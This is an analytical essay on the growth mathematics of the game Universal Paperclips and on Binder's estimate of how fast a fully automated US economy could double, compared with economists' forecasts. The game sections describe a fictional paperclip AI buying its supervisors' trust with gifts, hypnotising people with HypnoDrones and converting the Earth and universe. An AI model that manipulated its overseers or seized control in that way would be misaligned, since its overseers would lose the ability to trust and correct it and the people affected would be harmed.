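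The prices in Universal Paperclips Wiki's *MegaClippers*, a page written by players, fit two formulas. If the business already owns n machines of a type, the next one costs

AutoClipper: 5 + 1.1ⁿ dollars

MegaClipper: 1,000 × 1.07ⁿ dollars.

The MegaClipper, a later machine, makes 500 clips per second. The first AutoClipper costs $5 and the first MegaClipper costs $500, which are exceptions to the usual pricing.

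The table below shows how the first formula affects growth if every clip sells for the opening price of 25 cents and uses 2 cents' worth of wire, leaving a profit of 23 cents.

| AutoClippers owned | Price of the next one | Payback time | Doubling time if the price stayed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.10 | 27 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 10 | $7.59 | 33 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 25 | $15.83 | 69 seconds | 48 seconds |
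| 50 | $122.39 | 8.9 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| 75 | $1,276.89 | 93 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 100 | $13,785.61 | 16.6 hours | 11.5 hours |

The fixed $5 makes up more than half the price of each of the first 17 machines, so payback time rises slowly and early growth is close to exponential. After that, most of the price comes from the part that rises by 10% with each purchase, so each machine costs nearly 10% more than the one before but still adds one clip per second.

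MegaClippers follow the same pattern, and their price doubles about every ten purchases. The second hundred cost $10.7 billion, 868 times as much as the first hundred, and add the same output. *The Math of Idle Games, Part I*, published by Game Developer, explains that designers of idle games, in which numbers keep rising with little input from the player, usually pair exponentially rising costs with output that rises more slowly. This keeps growth from getting out of control in the first few minutes. It is a poor guide to real factories, because a machine's price does not normally rise with the number its buyer already owns.

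The AI needs its supervisors' trust to add processors and memory. It earns a point of trust when total production reaches 3,000 clips, then 5,000, 8,000, 13,000, 21,000 and onward along the Fibonacci sequence. Each point therefore takes about 1.6 times as many clips as the last, so a business whose production doubles at regular intervals gains trust only at a steady pace. Late in the stage, the player can also buy trust with gifts to the supervisors. The first gift costs $500,000 and the price doubles each time, so ten gifts would cost $511.5 million, just over half of it for the tenth.

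### How removing a bottleneck causes a jump

These prices alone would bring the business almost to a halt within a few hours. Research projects keep it going by lifting one limit after another.

In the first stage, the bottleneck can be the machines, the wire supply or customer demand. Suppose the machines can make 1,000 clips per second, there is enough wire for 400 and customers want 50. If a marketing campaign raised demand tenfold, to 500, sales would rise only to 400, because wire would become the bottleneck. A campaign ten times more effective would also take sales to 400. The size of a jump depends on the spare capacity elsewhere, which can build up during a long stall.

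The project that unlocks MegaClippers appears once the player owns 75 AutoClippers. Without upgrades, those 75 machines make 75 clips per second, and the next one would cost $1,277 and add one clip per second. The first MegaClipper costs $500 and adds 500 clips per second, raising total capacity almost eightfold.

Demand then becomes the bottleneck, because customers will not buy that many clips at 25 cents. The Universal Paperclips Wiki warns that players may have to cut the price to 4 cents or lower to clear their stock. At 4 cents, the business has to sell more than six times as many clips to bring in the same revenue.

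Other projects then raise demand and stretch the wire supply. Their exact effects appear in the code of a copy of the game on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software. The copy replaces the paperclip business with a machine-learning company and the AutoClippers with interns. It also changes many of the costs, but its boosts to machine output and wire match those listed on the wiki.

| Limit | How the upgrades combine | Total effect |
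|---|---|---|
| AutoClipper output | 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 5 | 7.5 times |
| Wire per spool | 1.5 × 1.75 × 2 × 3 × 11 | 173 times |
| Effectiveness of marketing | 1.5 × 2 × 5 | 15 times |

The four AutoClipper upgrades add together, raising output by a factor of 7.5. If they multiplied like the wire upgrades, they would raise it by a factor of about 20. The wire upgrades end the wire shortage, and the wiki describes the cost of wire after the last one as practically meaningless. Buying out the AI's biggest rival raises demand another fivefold, and a full monopoly raises it another tenfold.

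The player often runs short of resources that lie outside production. Projects use up operations, which are units of computing, and some also use up creativity, which builds up while the AI's memory is full. Others use up yomi, a currency that the AI earns by predicting the results of strategy tournaments. The wiki describes long plateaus in which the player has plenty of clips and money but must wait for operations, creativity or yomi.

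One advanced strategy delays investment in machines. The player uses a program that clicks the "make paperclip" button 50 to 80 times a second, and buys no AutoClippers until after the project that raises their output by 500%. The program does the work of about 75 basic AutoClippers, which would cost roughly $13,000. A relaxed player finishes the stage in three to five hours, and a fast one in less than an hour. Reinvesting immediately is therefore not always the fastest way to grow, particularly when much better machines will soon be available and a program outside the game can do the work for free.

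A jump in output is poor evidence that a business will keep doubling faster, because it may soon reach another bottleneck. Similarly, a stall does not show that growth has reached its limit. The game always offers a project that removes the current shortage, but a real business can't count on finding a way to remove its own.

### Stage two: machines made of clips

The first stage ends when the AI has earned 100 points of trust and uses them to release the HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". Customers, money and marketing then disappear, and the AI builds its machines out of the paperclips it produces. With the Earth as its source of matter, it runs a self-replicating factory with full closure.

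Production becomes a chain in which harvester drones gather matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into clips. Solar farms power all three. In *Have I hit a dead end in Universal Paperclips*, a player asked on a help site why output had stayed at zero. The player had no clip factory, and no other part of the chain can make clips.

These are the wiki's figures for each machine before upgrades. The price formulas are fitted to the wiki's price lists and give the price of the nth machine bought.

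| Machine | Output per second | Power in megawatts | Price in clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvester drone | 5.24 billion grams of matter | uses 1 | n^2.25 million |
| Wire drone | 3.24 billion inches of wire | uses 1 | n^2.25 million |
| Factory | 100 billion clips | uses 200 | 100 million, then 1, 9, 72 and 504 billion |
| Solar farm | none | supplies 50 | 10 million for the first, then n^2.78 × 100 million |

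If one gram of matter makes one inch of wire and one inch makes one clip, output in billions of clips per second is

output = power factor × the smallest of (5.24 × harvesters, 3.24 × wire drones, 100 × factories).

The power factor is the power supplied divided by the power needed, up to a maximum of 1. A player can put these rules into a spreadsheet and try different purchases. The simulation below starts with one of each machine, which together cost 112 million clips.

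| Step | Harvesters | Wire drones | Factories | Solar farms | Output, billion clips per second | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | Power |
| 2. Add three solar farms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.2 | Wire |
| 3. Add a wire drone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5.2 | Harvesting |
| 4. Balance the chain | 19 | 31 | 1 | 5 | 99.5 | None; all nearly balanced |

The three farms cost 7.5 billion clips, or about nine seconds of output at the starting rate, and raise output fourfold. Wire supply then limits output, and a second wire drone costs 4.76 million clips, which the business makes in less than two thousandths of a second. Balancing the chain costs another 36 billion clips, or seven seconds of output at the third step's rate, and raises output 19-fold. Output rises more than a hundredfold in under 20 seconds of production, not counting the time the player spends clicking.

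Buying the wrong machine can reduce output. Suppose the player buys a second factory after step 2, for a billion clips. It has no extra wire to work with, but it still draws 200 megawatts, which halves the power factor. Output falls from 3.2 billion clips per second to 1.6 billion.

The balance in the last row agrees with advice that players reached separately. Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Wire Drones* recommends about 1.618 wire drones (the golden ratio) for each harvester, and a harvester handles about 1.618 times as much as a wire drone. One factory and its 50 drones need 250 megawatts, the output of exactly five solar farms, and the wiki also recommends five farms per factory.

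Even so, the balanced chain would need about 1.9 billion years to convert the game's Earth (6 × 10²⁷ grams). Upgrades reduce that to minutes. The tenth factory unlocks an upgrade that multiplies factory output by 100, and the twentieth unlocks another that multiplies it by 1,000. Drones get similar boosts at 500 and 5,000 drones. A project called Momentum lets all fully powered machines keep gaining speed, to more than ten times their normal rate.

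The largest boost comes after 50 factories, when each factory added "increases every factory's output 1,000x", according to the wiki. This probably means that each one adds 1,000 to a shared multiplier, so output would rise with the square of the number of factories. If each one instead multiplied output by 1,000, three more factories would raise it a billionfold, which doesn't fit the wiki's advice to build about 200 factories and allow a few minutes to use up the wire.

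| Factories | Clips per second | Time to convert the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without upgrades | 100 billion | 1.9 billion years |
| 50, after the first two factory upgrades | 500 quadrillion | 380 years |
| 200, if the last bonus adds up | 400 sextillion | 4.2 hours |

These times leave out Momentum, which at ten times normal speed would shorten the last one to about 25 minutes. They also assume that the drones keep up. The counter of remaining matter therefore barely moves for nearly the whole stage, then drops to zero before the player has much time to react. Unlike the bacteria in Bartlett's bottle, which doubled at a constant rate, the rate here jumps whenever the player reaches a threshold that Lantz set.

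### Stage three: probes that copy themselves

Once the AI has used up Earth's matter, it dismantles its facilities and launches probes into space. A probe can build more probes, as well as factories and drones. The player divides a limited number of design points among the probes' abilities to travel, explore, copy themselves, survive hazards, build other machines and fight. Each probe takes 100 quadrillion clips to build. At one gram per clip, that is 100 billion tonnes, a billion times the mass of NASA's lunar seed.

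Each probe takes the same amount of resources to build, however many already exist, which changes the growth law. The next table shows how the number of machines would grow if the AI reinvested everything, each machine added a fixed amount of output, and there were no upgrades or shortages.

| Stage | Price of the next machine | Growth in the number of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1: AutoClippers | Rises by nearly 10% each time, after a cheap start | Roughly with the logarithm of time |
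| 2: drones | Rises as n^2.25 | As time^0.44 |
| 3: probes | Fixed | Exponential |

In the second stage, ten times as much time would yield only 2.8 times as many drones. The first two stages so depend on upgrades for their rapid growth, and only the third keeps the resources needed per copy constant, which real exponential growth requires.

Losses can still reverse this growth. Dust, radiation and other hazards destroy probes, and some probes undergo value drift, meaning they stop sharing the AI's goal. Once there are a million of these Drifters, they start to fight the AI's probes. The wiki recommends at least ten design points at the start, with six on surviving hazards and four or more on replication. With fewer, the swarm slowly dies out unless the player keeps launching new probes by hand. A player who puts too many points into replication and too few into combat can also lose probes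 faster than they multiply.

Each extra design point also increases the risk of value drift. In the simulated robot colony, copying errors made new robots less reliable. In the game, an error removes a probe from the AI's side and adds one to the enemy's, so it does roughly twice the damage. An AI that hands its work to copies therefore risks having them stop working for it.

If the swarm survives and explores the whole universe, the AI has made 30,000 sexdecillion paperclips, or 3 × 10⁵⁵, according to PCGamesInsider.biz. Reaching that total from one clip takes 184 doublings, and the 92nd roughly uses up the Earth. At a steady doubling time, using up the rest of the universe would therefore take no longer than using up the Earth did, and less than 1% of the universe would be explored during about the first 93% of the third stage.

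### When to stop building and start producing

An AI that wants paperclips has to stop building factories at some point and make paperclips. Suppose that it has one machine and T years until a deadline. The stock of machines grows at rate g while they build more machines. After s years, they all switch to making paperclips. The product is then

total product = e^(gs) × (T − s),

measured in machine-years, where one machine-year is what a single machine makes in a year. The first factor is the number of machines at the switch, and the second is the time they have left. Waiting increases the first and reduces the second. The total is greatest when the two effects balance:

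g × (T − s) = 1, so s = T − 1/g.

With continuous compounding, a machine takes 1/g years to build a copy of itself. It could have spent that time making paperclips, so a new machine is worthwhile only if it will have more than 1/g years left to make them. The final production phase therefore lasts 1/g years, however distant the deadline. If T is less than 1/g, the AI should make paperclips from the start.

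With yearly doubling, g is 0.693 and the final phase lasts 1.44 years. For a ten-year deadline, the AI should switch after 8.56 years.

| Year of switch | Machines at the switch | Total product, machine-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 160 |
| 7 | 128 | 384 |
| 8 | 256 | 512 |
| 8.56 | 377 | 543 |
| 9 | 512 | 512 |
| 9.5 | 724 | 362 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0 |

The best plan yields about 54 times as many paperclips as the AI would make by using its one machine to produce them from the start. Switching to paperclip production half a year early or late reduces the total by only about 6%, but waiting until the deadline leaves the AI with 1,024 machines and no paperclips. With a 20-year deadline, the best plan yields about 28,000 times as many paperclips as producing them from the start.

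This AI would make no paperclips for eight and a half years, while its machines doubled in number every year. Annual paperclip production would then rise immediately to the output of 377 machines. Observers would get more warning from counting machines than from counting paperclips.

If new machines take time to come into service, the switch from building machines to making paperclips comes earlier, because machines ordered too late do not start work in time. If each machine makes 0.693 of a new machine per year and new machines take an extra year to come into service, the switch comes a year earlier, at year 7.56. Without a deadline, a shortage of matter or a preference for having clips sooner, the AI would never make any paperclips, because another year of building would always lead to more of them later.

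Lantz's game avoids this in the second stage because the player can turn machines back into clips at full value. With free and instant recycling, the best plan is to keep building until the deadline and then dismantle everything. In the ten-year example, that yields 1,477 machine-years' worth of clips, which is e (2.718) times the total without recycling. Players also use recycling to shift capacity along the production chain. Once the harvesters have gathered all the matter, players dismantle them and spend the clips on wire drones, which they later dismantle to build factories. Real scrap is worth much less than a working machine, so the best plan for a real factory is closer to the switch at 1/g.

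In the first stage, rising prices limit how many machines are worth buying. An AutoClipper that earns 23 cents a second will earn $828 in an hour, so a player with an hour left should stop at 71 machines, because the next would cost $874. With ten hours left, the limit is 95 machines, only a third more.

*Cookie Clicker* (2018), a mathematical study of another clicker game, analyzes how quickly a player can reach a given total. With one type of machine at a fixed price, the shortest time is approximately the payback time multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the target to the machine's price. Making the target 1,000 times larger adds only about 6.9 payback times.

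The paper also shows that, with many kinds of machine, finding the fastest way to reach a given rate of production is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. The rule that gives year 8.56 applies only when there is one kind of machine, so a business with many kinds would have to rely partly on rules of thumb.

### What the game leaves out

Many of the game's simplifications help the AI. The AI has one important rival on Earth, Global Fasteners, and can take control of it for $1 million. Nobody copies the AI's technology or competes for its materials, and no government intervenes. People do not resist after the HypnoDrones appear. If the AI runs out of both wire and money in the first stage, it can give up a point of trust for another spool of wire instead of going bankrupt.

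Research never fails either. The player can see what each available project requires and what it does before choosing it, and gets the benefit at once. A cure for cancer takes 25,000 operations, and world peace takes 30,000 operations and 15,000 yomi. A real company would have to pay for research without knowing whether it would work, and might never get past a particular bottleneck.

A factory starts running as soon as the player buys it, so the construction lag is zero. This matters most in the second stage, where a balanced chain can earn back its cost in less than half a second, so even a one-minute lag would drastically slow growth.

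The energy figures are unrealistic too. A balanced factory with its drones uses 250 megawatts to make 100 billion one-gram clips per second, or 0.0025 joules per clip. Making a gram of steel from ore takes roughly 20,000 joules, about eight million times as much. The upgrades raise output another 100,000-fold, with no increase in power use listed in their descriptions. To leave the Earth and colonise the universe, the AI needs 10 million megawatt-seconds of stored energy, which a large power station produces in about three hours.

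The third stage does not model the speed-of-light limit. Even at light speed, the volume that real probes could reach would grow only with the cube of time. They would therefore run short of new matter long before they doubled 92 times, much as the machines on a flat lunar surface run short of free sides.

Lantz had to make the game last an evening or two, so he set the sizes and timing of the jumps to fit. The game can illustrate how a bottleneck turns smooth investment into sudden growth, or why price rules matter so much. It isn't evidence of how fast an actual AI could build factories, because Lantz chose the costs, the outputs and the order in which the shortages disappear.

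### What Lantz intended and how critics read it

GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* describes Lantz as the director of New York University's Game Center and a founder of Area/Code, a studio that the games company Zynga bought in 2011. He has said that people have little natural feel for exponential growth, and that a clicker game lets them work directly with numbers that grow this way. Universal Paperclips does this well, although much of what feels like exponential growth in the first two stages comes from upgrades.

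He also wanted to convey what it is like to pursue an arbitrary goal. He told *Wired* in 2017 that an addictive game gives players direct experience of being completely driven by one. A player who stays up late to convert the last of the galaxy into paperclips has no use for them, and neither does Bostrom's AI. The player's behavior is a good answer to people who find the thought experiment absurd because they think nobody could care that much about paperclips.

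Critics tend to describe the game in terms of business. GamesBeat calls the plot "essentially a hostile takeover of the entire planet", and PCGamesInsider.biz sees the ending as the ultimate conclusion of consumerism. These descriptions fit the first stage, where the AI uses slogans, jingles and finally hypnosis to make people want more clips. They fit the later stages less well, because after the HypnoDrones are released there are no consumers and the AI keeps making clips that nobody will buy.

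At the end of the game, the leader of the Drifters offers the AI exile in a new universe. A player who accepts starts the game again there, while a player who refuses dismantles the probes, the drones, the factories and finally the AI's own processors and memory to make the last few clips.

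## The United States economy as a factory that copies itself

Lantz made up the costs in Universal Paperclips, but government statisticians measure how much steel, electricity and machinery each real industry uses, in enough detail to calculate how fast industry could copy itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does this calculation for the United States, assuming that robots and computers do all the work, and finds a doubling time of about a year. Most forecasters expect the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, which would double it in about 28 years, or by about 4% if AI advances rapidly, which would double it in about 18.

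Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, posted the calculation as a series on the forum LessWrong. It has not gone through peer review, and he had help from the AI model Claude with all aspects of the project, most heavily in the appendices. Binder calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, but doesn't estimate how likely such an economy is.

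The calculation uses input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. The column for cars, for example, shows how many dollars of steel, glass, electricity and other inputs go into each dollar's worth of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the country would need in 1950. He came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

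### An economy with two industries

Suppose a machine can make either one unit of steel or one new machine per year, and each new machine contains half a unit of steel. Planners of an economy with 120 machines have to decide how many should make steel.

| Machines making steel | Steel made | New machines | Growth in a year | What goes to waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 48 | 40% | Half of the machine-makers stand idle |
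| 40 | 40 | 80 | 67% | Nothing |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 50% | Half of the steel |

The best share, s, is the one at which steel output exactly meets the need for steel:

s = 0.5 × (1 − s), so s = 1/3.

The other two thirds of the machines make machines, so the stock grows at a rate g of 0.67 per year and doubles in 1.04 years. If 10% of machines wear out each year, g falls to 0.57 and the doubling time rises to 1.2 years.

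This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Growing at this rate requires a particular mix of industries, here one steel-making machine for every two machine-making machines. An economy with a different mix grows more slowly until it adjusts. A planner with a distant deadline should move to the fastest-growing mix and stay there for most of the time, a result known as the turnpike theorem.

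With hundreds of industries, the same balance has to hold for every product:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn equipment + g × equipment in use + consumption.

With consumption set to zero, the only unknowns are the growth rate and the mix of industries. A computer can solve for both at once, because only one mix without negative outputs can grow at the maximum rate.

### From two industries to 398

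The latest detailed US tables describe 402 industries in 2017, and Binder uses 398 of them. Separate government data show what equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out, typically 10 to 20% a year for equipment and 2 to 4% for structures. He adds $7.1 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, which private industry also needs, bringing the total value of equipment and structures to about $34 trillion.

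If labour cost nothing, the growth rate would depend mainly on how many hours a week the machines ran.

| Plant use | What it means | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| Full production | No idle machines during existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Emergency | Round-the-clock staffing, as in wartime, with normal maintenance | 0.85 | 0.82 |
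| Every hour | No downtime at all | 1.38 | 0.50 |

Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the last two levels. The theoretical maximum is so much higher partly because some industries now use their equipment for only a small part of the week. Construction sites operate for about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so the same cranes and excavators could in principle do four times as much building if they ran continuously.

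These rates hold only if a machine wears out at the same speed however much it produces. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by 0.025 under emergency use and by 0.09 with machines running continuously.

The calculation also assumes full closure. The NASA team took Earth's industry as proof that this is possible, and Binder in effect calculates how fast such an industry could grow. But only the world economy as a whole is closed. The United States imports many of its machines and parts, and the model treats these imports as if American industries had made them by their usual methods.

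Averages can also hide a bottleneck. Electronics is a modest part of Binder's growing economy, but a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips. A model with 398 industries could show plenty of electronics even if a shortage of these machines were holding back the real economy.

### Robots and computers in place of workers

Labour would not be free, because the economy would have to build the robots and computers that replace workers. Binder therefore adds a robot industry and a computer industry. Replacing any worker takes computing, and replacing one who does physical work also takes a robot body.

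He assumes that a humanoid robot body costs $30,000, about the price of a car with similar parts. If the robot works almost around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in six weeks.

For computing, Binder starts from an estimate that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations per second. A server with eight AI chips does about 30 times that and runs all week, so it could replace about 130 workers. The server and its share of the data centre cost $425,000. Binder gives a payback time of about a week, but the figure in his appendix, five cents of data-centre capital per dollar of yearly wages, implies about two and a half weeks.

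| Plant use | Growth rate, free labour | With robot and computing costs | With both costs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

In the tenfold case, robot bodies cost close to what humanoid robots cost today, which is hundreds of thousands of dollars. For computing, the tenfold case covers only part of the uncertainty, because plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain span a factor of 10,000. If the true requirement were a hundred times the central estimate, a server would replace 1.3 workers instead of 130 and take nearly five years to pay for itself. Growth would then be much slower than any figure in the table.

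In the fastest-growing economy, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. Robots and data centres together make up only about 2%. The model's growth rate applies to an economy that already has this mix, which today's economy would need several years to reach.

### Lags and consumption

Binder then allows for more expensive mining and fuel, construction delays, and people who want to consume some of the output. Each column of growth rates below also accounts for the factors in the columns to its left.

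| Plant use | Free labour | Robots and computing | Mining and fuel extraction that need twice the equipment | Lags | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Every hour | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

With lags included, the doubling time is between 9 and 18 months. Including consumption raises it to between 1.2 and 3 years.

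The lag column uses an assumed average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Materials arrive throughout construction, so a six-month average wait corresponds to a one-year project. Most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as current best practice.

Longer lags slow growth but do not stop it. At emergency use, before the extra mining costs, a two-year lag for structures and a six-month lag for equipment reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assigns each industry its own lag and gets 0.68. That figure excludes all time companies spend on permits and regulation, so it describes what builders could physically do rather than what any government would currently allow.

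Consumption takes away the most. Binder uses a standard economic rule for dividing output between present consumption and future growth:

growth rate = (von Neumann rate − discount rate) ÷ η.

The discount rate measures how much less people value later consumption, partly because a disaster might prevent it. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and most estimates lie between 1 and 2. The last column of the table corresponds to a discount rate of 0.10 and an η of 1.5, which means reinvesting a little over half of output after subtracting wear.

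Wear makes the reinvestment share matter more. In the two-industry economy with 10% wear, reinvesting everything gives growth of 0.57. Reinvesting half gives 0.33 minus the same 0.10, or 0.23, which is less than half as much.

Binder expects competition to push reinvestment up. If two equal countries could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the output of the second after two years. This is a reason to expect high investment from rivals in an arms race, but less so from a single owner with no serious competitor or a democracy whose voters want the goods now.

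### Which resources run short

Fast growth uses up the best deposits first. As ore gets poorer, mines have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal, so they need more equipment. Binder estimates how much more equipment they would need if the world economy were two, five or ten times its present size.

| Metal | Equipment per tonne at 2 times today's economy | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
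| Iron | 1.0 times today's | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, for strong magnets | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Copper is the most important of the scarcer metals. The ore miners dug in 1900 averaged about 2% copper; today it averages about 0.5%. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take roughly as much copper as has ever been mined. The next ore to be mined would then be 0.37% copper. If the economy grew to ten times its current size, that figure would fall to about 0.15%.

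Below a concentration of about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can pick out. Its atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, the economy would grow tenfold, or double 3.3 times, in less than four years.

This matters less because copper has substitutes. Aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section of copper wire to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Mining is also a small part of the economy, so even if the mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment, the growth rate at emergency use would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75.

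Some minor metals have fewer substitutes. One type of machine for making hydrogen from water needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt, and the world produces seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year. That entire supply would be enough for fewer than 20 gigawatts of new machines annually. Other designs do without iridium, so a shortage would restrict which machines could be built without limiting growth as a whole.

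Oil is a much tighter limit than any metal. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that building the present stock of capital used roughly 500 billion barrels. A fourfold expansion means building three more such stocks, which would use all the remaining oil even if none went to other uses, such as driving and heating. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach that size in two years. Natural gas would last until the economy was about eight to ten times its present size, and coal far longer, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

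A growing machine economy would therefore have to replace most fossil fuels early. The next table shows the growth rate at emergency use for an economy that runs entirely on one energy source. It uses projected 2030 costs for the electric options and ignores lags.

| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 |
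| Wind | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 |

Solar and wind appear to grow quickly because their figures leave out the storage needed for calm weather and darkness. Even four hours of batteries would not power a grid through a winter night, so a reliable solar economy would grow more slowly than the last row shows.

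Binder's summary figures are more favourable than this. They are based on doubling the equipment needed for mining and fuel extraction, which lowers the rate at emergency use to 0.70. Nuclear power or solar with batteries would instead lower it to between 0.45 and 0.50. With the same lags as before, the rate would be about 0.40 to 0.44, a doubling time of 1.6 to 1.7 years. This is a better central estimate than 1.2 years for an economy that has used up its cheap oil, and it agrees with a remark in Binder's essay that electrification would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

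Suppose every pessimistic assumption holds at once, with robots and computing at ten times the central cost, an electric economy, the same lags and the same consumption rule. If the reductions multiply, which is only roughly right, growth at emergency use is around 0.10 a year, and the economy doubles every six or seven years. It no longer doubles every year, but it still grows several times faster than the United States has over the long run. Reasonable changes to the physical costs therefore do not explain most of the gap between Binder and the economists.

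### Other countries and older methods

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. The growth rate ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. He leaves out Ireland because multinational companies' accounting inflates its output, and the United Kingdom because its capital data appear faulty. The US rate is also 0.54 with these tables, compared with 0.61 in the detailed model.

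The agreement shows that the result does not depend on a peculiarity of American statistics. It tests the method itself less strongly, because any mistake in how the model treats labour or bottlenecks would affect every country in the same way. China, the world's largest manufacturer, is not an OECD member, and Binder could not find reliable data for it.

In the third part of the series, he asks how a robot economy might change its production methods. Offices would be unnecessary. Machines could be cheaper and less durable, since in an economy that doubles every year, equipment built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the total for most of its life. Cheap robot labour would also favour older methods that used more workers and less machinery. The von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies have bought machines to save on wages.

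With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The best-supported change is removing offices and other things that only human workers need, which gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year after accounting for lags. The higher figures depend on engineering guesses about durability and on matching products across 70 years of statistics, so they deserve much less weight than the basic calculation.

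### Why economists expect slower growth

The best-known low forecast of AI's economic effect comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024). Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. For example, if AI affected 5% of tasks, weighted by cost, and saved 13% on them, productivity would rise by 0.65%. Using published evidence, he estimates a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. He thinks even this may be too high, because the evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. He forecasts that GDP, the total value of goods and services, will rise by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

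Binder objects that Acemoglu's estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. The objection is fair if the estimate is meant to forecast what any future AI could do. But Acemoglu's method is suited to small improvements in an economy that otherwise stays the same, not to an economy with no workers. Neither calculation refutes the other, because their assumptions are so different.

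A larger survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), covered much more capable systems. It collected predictions from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, experts expected growth of around 4% by 2050. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a slightly lower figure from the survey team, 3.5%. The team found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive.

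Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Jones calls such steps "weak links". US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity and computers spread. Jones thinks AI could raise it, but that weak links will delay most of the gain.

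### Output limited by its weakest link

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) turns this argument into a model. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, each product requires tasks in fixed proportions. When σ is below one, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if output from some tasks is unlimited.

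Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output rises by the factor

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the US economy. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, making all cognitive work infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, GDP would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only roughly.

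They also simulate the future, with automation and research each speeding up the other. If machines keep improving at their past rate across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Growth then becomes faster than exponential, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always needed people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model has left out whatever would stop the growth.

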